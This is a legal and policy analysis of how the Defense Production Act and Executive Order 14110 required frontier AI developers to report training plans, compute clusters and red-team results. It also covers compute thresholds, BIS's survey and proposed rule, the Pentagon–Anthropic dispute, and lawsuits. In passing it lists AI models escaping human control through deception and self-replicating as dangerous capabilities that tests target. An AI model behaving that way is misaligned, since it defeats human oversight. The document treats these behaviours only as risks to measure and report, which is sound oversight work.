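A company can ask BIS to excuse it if it has no physical presence in the United States, has nothing to do with the subject of the survey, closed more than a year ago or has been in business for less than a year. BIS can also grant an exemption if answering would be impractical or take too much time. The exemption for new companies makes sense for a survey of established suppliers but could cause problems in AI, where experienced researchers sometimes leave a large developer to start a rival. However, BIS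 could refuse the exemption to a new company with a dangerous model.

Extensions generally last no more than two weeks, although a company can ask for another. Asking doesn't suspend the deadline, so a prudent company keeps working on its answers until BIS replies. BIS can return an incomplete response with a new deadline. If a company doesn't respond, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a court to enforce it.

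BIS treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company requests confidentiality. It publishes results only in combined form, so readers cannot tell which company said what. It also tells respondents that their answers are exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Only the under secretary who runs BIS can order disclosure, after determining that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of the national defense.

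The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the results in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* on 6 December 2024, about eleven months after the survey went out. BIS found that companies had limited knowledge of where their chips came from. Kharon, which sells supply-chain risk data, reports that only 17 percent of chip users could confirm that their products contained no Chinese legacy chips. This would have been hard to learn from a voluntary survey, because companies that don't know their own supply chains have little desire to disclose that.

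Eleven months is too slow for an official facing a model release in 60 days, but much of that time went to collecting and analyzing answers from a large sample. SpaceNews reported that for a far larger study, of the space industry, BIS had sent more than 9,000 questionnaires and was planning a second wave for its suppliers' suppliers. A survey of frontier developers would need only a handful of letters, and the official could read each answer the day it arrived.

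Suppose BIS took ten days to define the survey and gave the developer thirty days to reply. The answer would be due on day 40. A two-week extension would move the deadline to day 54, six days before the release. Six days is just enough if the developer cooperates, but a dispute over a subpoena could easily last longer. An official who expected a dispute would set a shorter deadline and refuse the extension.

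Publishing averages could compromise confidentiality because there are so few developers. An average across four AI developers might reveal a good deal about each one, especially to the other three, whereas an average across several thousand chip buyers reveals almost nothing about any of them. BIS could avoid this problem by publishing nothing. Section 705 does not require it to publish a report, and the official in the example wants the results for the government's own use.

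BIS had also studied AI before. Bullock and colleagues note that the Commerce Department published an assessment of the American AI sector in August 1994. It was still the only such assessment when Baker was writing in 2021. The 1994 study is useful evidence that Commerce can treat AI as an industry relevant to defense. It is weaker support for requiring developers to keep reporting what their models might help a terrorist do, because a study of an industry's strength is done once and does not depend on any particular product being dangerous.

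### A president's objection to peacetime questions

When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in October 1992, he issued a statement warning, according to Baker, that assessing industries under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners and their workers.

Bush had a point, because the text of section 705 sets no limit on how many companies the government may question. Answering a long questionnaire costs money, particularly for small suppliers without lawyers or a compliance department. The companies get nothing in return, and their owners may reasonably ask why they must disclose business records when the country is not at war.

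But the 1992 signing statement is poor evidence that peacetime surveys are unlawful. A signing statement cannot repeal the law it accompanies, and that law made the fine for refusing to answer ten times larger. BIS went on surveying companies in peacetime, and in 2003 Congress added the sentence on industry studies, which President George W. Bush signed. The 1992 statement does show that discomfort with section 705 is older than the debate about AI, and that a president who held the power shared it with companies subject to it.

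His objection is also weaker against a survey of frontier developers than against one of the space industry. A few very large companies would have to answer, and in the example the developer has already done the tests, so sending in the results would take much less work than producing them did.

### Agreements among competitors under section 708

Section 705 works on one company at a time, but some safety problems involve several. Suppose two developers find that their next models can each help an amateur make a pathogen. Each would delay its release by six months to improve its safeguards, but only if the other did too. If they simply agree to delay, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell.

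Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to its preparedness programs. The government can then consult companies and approve an agreement among them. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the chair of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies can use the defense in both lawsuits and prosecutions, but only for actions they show they took under the agreement.

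Obama's 2012 order lets Commerce and several other departments sponsor such agreements. It has the secretary of homeland security write the general rules for them, subject to the attorney general's approval. In March 2020 Trump gave the health and homeland security secretaries authority to use section 708 against COVID-19, so that companies could cooperate more closely in making and distributing medical supplies.

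The administration could have tried something similar for AI safety in 2023. Developers might have shared their test questions on biological risks, warned one another about ways to defeat safeguards, or agreed on a limit to how much help a model may give. They probably did not need section 708 for most of this, because sharing safety methods seldom raises prices or reduces choice. The Frontier Model Forum was founded in July 2023 without an approved agreement under the act. Section 708 would have been worth using mainly for a joint promise to delay or restrict a product, where the antitrust risk is much greater.

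Such a promise would have been an imperfect fit for section 708, which Congress wrote for preparedness programs and for expanding production capacity and supply. Delaying a release reduces supply, so the administration would have had to present the delay as preparation for a biological attack, a plausible but untested argument. A third developer could also have declined to join and released its own model while the other two waited. In his October order, Biden relied on the act's power to obtain information and set up no agreement of this kind.

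### Title I and the threat against Anthropic

Under Title I, if the president considers a contract necessary or appropriate for the national defense, he can require any company he finds capable of performing it to accept it and put it ahead of other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market.

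Most uses of Title I are routine. Baker puts them at more than 300,000 a year for the Defense Department alone. A typical order puts the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, for instance, the government used the act to get priority on contracts for food, bottled water and manufactured housing.

In February 2026 the Pentagon considered using the DPA to gain broader use of a company's AI rather than to obtain information about it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the Defense Department but objected to the use of its technology for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing the contract. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a supply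 chain risk, or to invoke the DPA to use its products on broader terms without its consent. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

AP reported that an order under the act might have forced Anthropic to supply a version of its model without built-in safety limits, or to remove ethical restrictions from its contract. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University who studies industrial policy, said either would be unprecedented, because no administration had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

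The disagreement is about what counts as performing a contract. If Anthropic had been selling an unrestricted model to other customers and refusing the Pentagon, the case would have looked like an ordinary Title I order. But the Pentagon wanted a product or a set of terms that Anthropic did not offer. Dodge and others told AP that a company can resist an order for something it doesn't already produce, or one with unreasonable terms. The government could have answered that the statute's test is capability, and that Anthropic was plainly capable of removing its own restrictions. Past cases would not have helped either side much. Baker found surprisingly little litigation over the DPA, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Charlie Bullock, the lead researcher on the survey of existing federal powers cited earlier, thought a lawsuit was realistic if neither side gave way.

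The Pentagon's two threats were also hard to justify together, because the Pentagon would have to argue that a company's product is so risky that the military must avoid it and also so important that the military must be able to commandeer it.

By Thursday the Pentagon seemed to be dropping the DPA. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that if Anthropic did not agree to the department's terms by 5:01 p.m. the next day, the department would end the partnership and declare the company a supply chain risk, but he didn't mention the act. Anthropic refused. On Friday Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Neither step relied on the DPA, so no court had to decide whether Title I can force a developer to change its model.

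Section 705 is a much milder power than Title I because a company that answers a survey still decides what to make and on what terms to sell it. If the Pentagon had only wanted to know how often Claude made mistakes in military tasks, it could have asked BIS to question Anthropic under section 705. Anthropic might have disputed the scope of the inquiry, but it would not have had to alter its model or allow new uses of it. For the same reason, Biden's reporting duty was less drastic than the threat against Anthropic, though both rested on the same act.

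Section 705 gives the official no way to stop a release, even if the developer answers the 60-day request on day 54 and the answer shows that the model would give real help with a biological weapon. Title I is not an obvious remedy, because it is mainly a power to make companies act. Bullock and colleagues think it reasonably likely that the government will use Title I in some form to oversee frontier AI, and in theory the president could use his allocation power to direct scarce computing capacity away from the developer. But he would have to justify that as a way to meet defense needs, and a developer that had already trained its model might need little more computing power to release it.

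Members of Congress have since moved to narrow Title I. On 15 April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the president's use of Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If that had been the law in February, the Pentagon would have had to tie its demand on Anthropic to one of those emergencies.

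## How Executive Order 14110 joined the standards to the reporting power

In section 4 of Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the secretary of commerce two related jobs. Through NIST, the secretary would publish guidance on how to red-team powerful AI models. Under the DPA, the secretary would require developers to report how their models performed in those tests (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023).

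### Optional guidance and compulsory reports

Under section 4.1, NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developers to use in red-teaming their models. It also had to begin work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own tools for checking whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. No developer had to follow the guidelines or use the tools.

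Under section 4.2, Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from developers. Biden cited the DPA as a whole as the authority and left Commerce to rely on section 705. The reports had to include each model's results "in relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". This phrase connected NIST's guidance to Commerce's reporting power. A developer could ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but if it ran a test that followed the guidance, it had to report the results.

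The order therefore required companies to report their tests but not to run any. Section 4.2 did not require a company to red-team its model, hire outside testers, reach a particular score or delay a release.

Because the reports would start six months before NIST's guidance was due, the order includes a temporary rule. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

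- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

Read literally, the temporary rule was stricter than the permanent one, so companies could have reported less once NIST published its guidance. A developer that tested its model for biological risks in March 2024 using its own method would have had to report the results. If it ran the same test in September, after NIST had published its guidance, it could argue that the test was not "based on" that guidance and withhold the results. Commerce could reply that the DPA, rather than the wording of the order, sets the outer limit on what it may ask.

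### What companies had to report

The main duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. They had to report on three matters on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the models' weights, and how they protected the weights
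- red-team results, and what the company had done to improve them or otherwise make the model safer

Separately, any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This requirement could cover a cloud company that trained no models of its own.

The first item gave officials notice of a model before it existed, which neither the AI RMF nor the 2023 commitments had done. An official who knows that a company will start training in the spring has time to ask what tests it plans to run. The second item let the government question a company about how it protected its weights. Previously, the government had to accept a promise that storage was "appropriately secure".

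The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but of these, the temporary list of tests includes only biological weapons. Until NIST finished its guidance, the order did not specifically require a company to report that its model could help someone make nerve gas.

### Which models counted

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word), has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, including its weights), and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

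The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws; and escaping human control through deception. A model that can do these things meets the definition even if the public version refuses to, so a developer could not avoid reporting just by adding refusals.

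The fifth feature is hard to apply because nobody knows whether a model has it until someone tests the model. A developer could argue that its model was not a dual-use foundation model because it had done badly on biological tests, and that it therefore did not have to report the results. An official would need to see those results to dispute the claim.

The order avoided this problem with a compute threshold, since a company can count the operations used in training without knowing what the model can do. Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until Commerce set those conditions, the reporting duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genes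 and proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". It also says Commerce had 90 days to define the conditions for reporting, but the order attaches that deadline to the reporting requirement and sets none for the definition. The temporary thresholds could therefore stay in use indefinitely, and BIS was still using 10^26 operations in September 2024.

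The biological threshold fits awkwardly with the definition. A model trained only on protein sequences may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, and its data are hard to describe as broad or its uses as wide-ranging. But the temporary rule applied to "any model" over the threshold, so the better reading is that such a model was covered anyway.

### The thresholds in chips and days

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. The H100, a chip from Nvidia that many developers used in 2023 and 2024, can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. A developer with 10,000 H100s then gets

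10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations per second,

and needs about 25 million seconds, or roughly 290 days, to reach 10^26.

| Task | Chips | Time at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 10^26 operations | 10,000 H100s | About 290 days |
| Reach 10^26 operations | 100,000 H100s | About 29 days |
| Reach 10^23 operations, the biological line | 10,000 H100s | About 7 hours |
| Reach 10^23 operations, the biological line | 100 H100s | About 29 days |

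A university laboratory with 100 H100s could cross the compute threshold for biological models in a month, but only a company with access to a very large data center could cross the general threshold.

The order's cluster threshold covers machines that are in a single data center, are connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Because this is a theoretical maximum, the 40 percent adjustment does not apply. At 989 trillion operations per second each, about 101,000 H100s would reach it.

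But Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. By that figure, about 50,500 chips reach the threshold. The order doesn't specify which figure to use, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could calculate 0.6 × 10^20 and report nothing, or calculate 1.2 × 10^20 and report the cluster. It also doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

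The cluster threshold is also very high compared with the model threshold. The 10,000 chips in the first example are a tenth of a reportable cluster, yet they could train a reportable model in under ten months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) acknowledges that the cluster threshold misses some clusters capable of training frontier models, but says it should help the government identify the most important companies. The gap matters mainly if a developer hides a training run, because the government might not know about the cluster either.

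OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, the best-known frontier model in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's maximum of 312 trillion operations per second, they would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Epoch's estimate would therefore mean that the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed, which is plausible.

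### The models that crossed the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says the order's drafters set the threshold at 10^26 operations to exclude existing models and cover future ones. No publicly known model exceeded 10^26 when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out in February 2024, although one appeared to exceed the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still listed none above 10^26.

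According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in Epoch's data to cross the order's general threshold was xAI's Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, so no model publicly known to exceed that threshold was released while the order was in force. The reporting duty could still have mattered, because it covered planned and ongoing training, and a run of that size very likely began before the order was revoked.

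Epoch's table from mid-2025 lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate it labels speculative. It lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, a low-precision estimate that falls below the reporting threshold. Several prominent models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. When companies disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests, a method that is off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move either Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.5 across the threshold, so outsiders could not reliably tell which companies had to report.

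As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for another xAI model, Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Later models may well have used more, but developers seldom publish the number.

A fixed threshold covers more companies each year because the computing power used in frontier training runs has been growing four- or fivefold annually. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 would by 2030. Its projections for 2030 ranged from 61 models in a cautious scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. A survey of a few giant companies would become an industry-wide reporting system that included many models well behind the frontier. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

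Commerce could raise the threshold under the order. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines another option, which is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It projects a stable median of 14 to 16 models released within that range. If Grok 4 were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations, half the order's figure, and would cover GPT-4.5. But a company can only apply a relative threshold if it knows how much compute its largest rival used, which is usually secret. The government would have to collect the figures and publish a new threshold, perhaps once a year.

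### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo described the survey the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her description was broader than the order, which covers only models over the threshold. She didn't say what the government might do with the answers.

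Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that Commerce had used the DPA to compel reports on safety tests and large clusters. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to an AP report carried by Carrier Management (2024).

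Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the requirement reasonable given how much companies were spending and what their chief executives were saying about the technology. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, welcomed it but said much more was needed.

Little is public about the replies. The most informative statement is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), which reports that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they owned. The department didn't say how many companies replied, what their tests found, or whether any official acted on them.

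It is also unclear which models the companies had tested, since no publicly known general-purpose model had crossed the reporting threshold. They may have reported on unreleased models above it, or on smaller models, which the survey also covered. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have been protecting the confidential answers of a very small group of companies.

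*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the order proved such reporting was administratively workable, but that nobody had tested its accuracy against companies trying to evade it. The first conclusion is fair, since BIS designed a survey and got answers within a year. But BIS had approached only companies it already knew about, and some of them had promised the White House a few months earlier that they would share information.

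### The rule that BIS proposed

The survey collected answers once, but the order called for ongoing reports. BIS therefore drafted a regulation and published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) refers to the January survey as a pilot for the new system.

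Under the proposal, a company would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October of each year if it was carrying out a training run over the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

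The duty would apply to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS explicitly included universities and nonprofits. A foreign developer with no American presence would not be covered, even if Americans used its model.

BIS estimated that the reports would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one employee, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s.

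BIS also changed several of the order's terms.

| Subject | Temporary terms in the order | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Biological sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
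| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Red-team results | Tests based on NIST guidance, once it existed | Any relevant red-team testing |
| Other information | Not mentioned | Anything on safety, reliability or national security risks |

Some of these changes fixed problems. BIS settled the question of sparse calculations, so the owner of 60,000 H100s would know that it had nothing to report if it used 16-bit arithmetic. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one could have reported a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26. Without the condition on location, a company could no longer stay below the threshold by dividing its chips between two data centers if the connection between them was fast enough. The faster network requirement, however, narrows the reporting requirement,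 since a cluster connected at 200 gigabits per second would no longer count.

The most important change was that BIS dropped the words "based on guidance developed by NIST" from the duty to report red-team results. This meant a company could not withhold a test on the ground that it had used its own method, but it also meant the reporting duty was no longer tied to the standard. As under the AI RMF, a company could comply with either a rigorous test or a weak one. NIST's guidance would have influenced the reports only if companies chose to follow it or BIS asked about it.

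BIS said that section 4.2 of the order "mandates" the last item in the table, on other safety information, but the order's own list ends with red-team results. The addition was useful because BIS could use it to ask about chemical weapons or tests that a company had skipped. However, BIS would have had to defend it under the DPA rather than as a presidential instruction.

The quarterly schedule could also miss a fast project. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s decides on 16 April, the day after a deadline, to start a large training run. Its next notice is due on 15 July. If BIS replies that day and the company takes its full 30 days to respond, the answers arrive on 14 August, 120 days after the decision. The company could have trained the model in 29 days, tested it for two months and released it before BIS sent any questions. Most companies plan such runs further ahead, so a six-month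 forecast would usually include them, but the proposal does not tie any report to a release date.

There was another gap after training ended. BIS would send questions only after a company had notified it of a training run or a cluster. If the company answered in May and discovered something alarming about the finished model in June, it might have no new run to report in July and so receive no new questions. BIS wrote in the introduction to the proposal that companies would have to report updates, but the regulation itself required them only to confirm that they had no new runs or clusters. In practice, a frontier developer usually has another run coming, which would have given BIS a chance to ask.

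BIS asked for comments by 11 October 2024, particularly on the schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store such sensitive data. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Weaknesses in the drafting

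The order does not define "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model. A company might show intent when an engineer proposes a training run, when the board approves it, or when the company orders the chips. These events can be a year apart. BIS improved on this by asking about plans for the next six months, but it did not explain how firm a plan had to be. A company could delay its report by leaving formal approval until the last moment.

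The order required reports but not tests, so it also gave a company that feared its results a reason not to test. Section 705 does not expressly let the government order a test, but BIS could have required each company to list the dangers it had not tested for and explain why, much as the AI RMF recommends. If a company reported that it had trained a huge model without testing it for biological dangers, officials could have asked NIST to offer to test it.

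Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as more efficient training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. If the amount needed halved every year (an invented rate), a dangerous model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 0.8 × 10^26 in 2025, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it do more calculation after a user asks a question, which a limit on training compute does not count. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said in January 2024 that a model could be dangerous without crossing the threshold.

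This objection is right, but the threshold is still useful because a company can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The threshold is a sensible way to decide which companies to question first, though it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe. Commerce could have kept it for early notice and also required companies to report any smaller model that did well enough on a test for dangerous abilities. Biden's capability-based definition of a dual-use foundation model left room for such a rule, although the rule would also have given companies another reason to avoid testing.

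Companies could also try to get around the threshold deliberately. A developer could train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or train an existing model further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). BIS's wording may have allowed a third method. The order counts all the computing power used to train a model, while BIS's proposal refers to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations. A company that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stopped, and then used another 6 × 10^25 might claim to have done two runs, each below the threshold. BIS could have answered that it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and that this was one process with a pause.

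Finally, Commerce had no independent technical way to check the numbers companies gave it. Reports on clusters would have allowed a rough check. If a company said it had used 100,000 H100s to train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting threshold, the run should have taken about 26 days at 40 percent utilization. If the company's records showed that the chips had worked on the model for 60 days, BIS would have had good reason to ask for an explanation.

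## Checking whether the requirement was lawful

No court ruled on the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 before Trump revoked the order. Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, while his administration argued that national security justified using it. An official who wants to issue a similar requirement therefore has to estimate how a court would treat it. The court would probably start with the statute, because judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions. It would then consider free speech, searches and trade secrets.

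### Who objected, and why nobody sued

A week after Biden signed the order, Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) told the law firm's clients to expect a debate over whether the president had the authority to compel these disclosures, but left the question open. In January 2024, days before the first major deadlines, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were campaigning against the use of the DPA, according to a Politico article excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). On 2 February, Utah and 19 other states sent NIST a comment that Bullock and colleagues cite among the challenges to the order's legality. In March, The Washington Times (2024) reported that members of the House oversight committee disagreed about whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

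Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit challenging the requirement by July 2024. Nobody has fully explained why, but a likely reason is that few parties could have sued. A plaintiff in federal court has to show that the requirement harms it, and states and activists had no reports to file. A trade group could have sued on behalf of a member, but only if that member was one of the few companies above the thresholds.

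Those companies had little to gain from a lawsuit. The reports cost little to produce, several of the companies had recently promised the White House to share information, and none would have wanted to explain to the press why it was fighting a question about biological weapons. Companies also had to answer the January survey before a lawsuit could have got far. BIS never finished the rule on quarterly reports, so a judge might have called a challenge to it premature. After Trump promised to repeal the order, a company that objected could also wait for the election.

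The absence of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the requirement was lawful. A company that wanted a ruling could probably have obtained one. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit held in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* that courts could review an order by President Bill Clinton on federal contractors, after a lower court had ruled otherwise. A company could also have refused to answer and raised its objections if the government asked a court to enforce a subpoena.

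Even a weak lawsuit could help a developer that only needs time. In the 60-day example, a company whose answer is due on day 40 could sue on day 39. If the judge suspended the demand for three weeks while considering the case, the company could release its model before handing over the results. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, Ward (2025), a Pentagon official who works on the defense industry, raises a similar concern about using the DPA to prepare for war. Ward fears that the government could win its cases and still lose months or years to them.

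### Whether the DPA covers safety results

Section 705 gives the president wide latitude over what to ask, but he has to ask it for the purposes of the act.

Mehra argues that the Defense Production Act did not allow Biden to require these reports. She accepts that the wording of section 705 is broad, but she reads the whole act as a way to make sure the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. Most of her historical examples fit this reading. President Ford used the act to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Carter to fund research on synthetic fuels, and Reagan to develop fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons. AI was not in short supply in 2023, and Mehra puts the market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed his order. She also suspects that the government wanted the reports mainly to help it design future regulations.

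In giving his reasons, Biden wrote that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers and stifle competition. Mehra's other main argument is that these are general social harms with no clear connection to national defense.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the passages she quotes come from the opening of a long order that also dealt with subjects such as immigration and civil rights. The reporting section itself covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the theft of model weights. The order's definition of a covered model also refers to risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", a phrase Biden's drafters may well have borrowed from the DPA. The DPA uses almost the same words to define critical infrastructure, and counts protecting that infrastructure as national defense.

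Mehra's argument about supply is more serious, but it would make several other uses of the DPA unlawful too. She thinks Trump exceeded his authority under the act when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic, and that Biden did when he sped up the production of baby formula. Both orders concerned physical goods in short supply. A judge who adopted her reading would have to say that presidents of both parties had misused the DPA for years, and explain why Congress let the president collect information for studies of American industry, since a study can be useful when nothing is scarce.

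Bullock and colleagues call the public arguments against the order "legally dubious". Some critics objected that AI was not a national emergency, but Bullock and colleagues reply that section 705 does not require one. Another objection was that the act promotes production and cannot be used to restrict it. They answer that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as molding or machining its parts. They add that a White House council had already listed "safe and/or secure AI" among technologies that might matter to national security.

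Their best precedent is a 2018 BIS survey about the C-17, a military transport plane. The survey report has more than ten pages on spending for physical security and cybersecurity. That precedent supports asking a developer how it protects its model weights. It gives weaker support for asking whether a chatbot would help a terrorist, because BIS studied the security of the companies that make the plane, not what a criminal could do with one.

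The government's hardest task would be to name the part of the DPA that the reports would help it administer. The order didn't name one. BIS offered an answer in its September 2024 proposal. It argued that makers of military equipment were already using AI models, so the government needed to know whether the models were safe and reliable, and whether it should support the development of particular kinds.

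This reasoning works well for cyber tests. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its test results show both how much damage a criminal could do with it and how useful it could be to the armed forces. The reasoning is weaker for biological tests, because a model that helps amateurs grow viruses is of no obvious use to the armed forces. The government would have to rely on the homeland security argument, that the results would inform its own counterterrorism work. A court would probably accept this, given how much discretion section 705 gives the president, but the argument has more steps and a judge could reject any of them.

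### What *Reich* decided

Mehra relies on *Reich* for the rule that a president's order needs a clear connection, or nexus, to the purposes of the statute behind it. In that case, President Clinton had used the Procurement Act to bar government contracts with employers that permanently replaced workers on a lawful strike. Mehra argues that the D.C. Circuit would not let a president rely on a statute merely because an order might do some good, and that the same limit should apply to the DPA.

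But the court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, not because it lacked a nexus. That act generally lets employers hire permanent replacements. When the government asked for a rehearing, it argued for the first time that the Procurement Act overrode other laws. In a reply reproduced by FindLaw, the court said this contradicted the government's concession that a president could not order something another statute prohibited.

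The nexus test comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), according to a Justice Department opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site. The government won that case. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose* (2011) adds that even an "attenuated link" between an order and the goals of the Procurement Act may be enough.

*Reich* would therefore have been of limited use to a developer. No statute prohibited the government from asking for AI test results, so there was no conflict like the one that defeated Clinton's executive order. A court might still have borrowed the nexus test, since section 705 also requires a connection, but that would have suited Biden's lawyers because the government usually passes that test.

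### Reports without an end date

Bullock and colleagues have doubts about the order too. They call it unusual because Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date, whereas BIS had generally used section 705 for surveys of an industry at one moment. They also think that using the section so aggressively in peacetime raises potentially troubling questions about executive overreach, and cite the 1992 signing statement in which the first President Bush objected to peacetime surveys.

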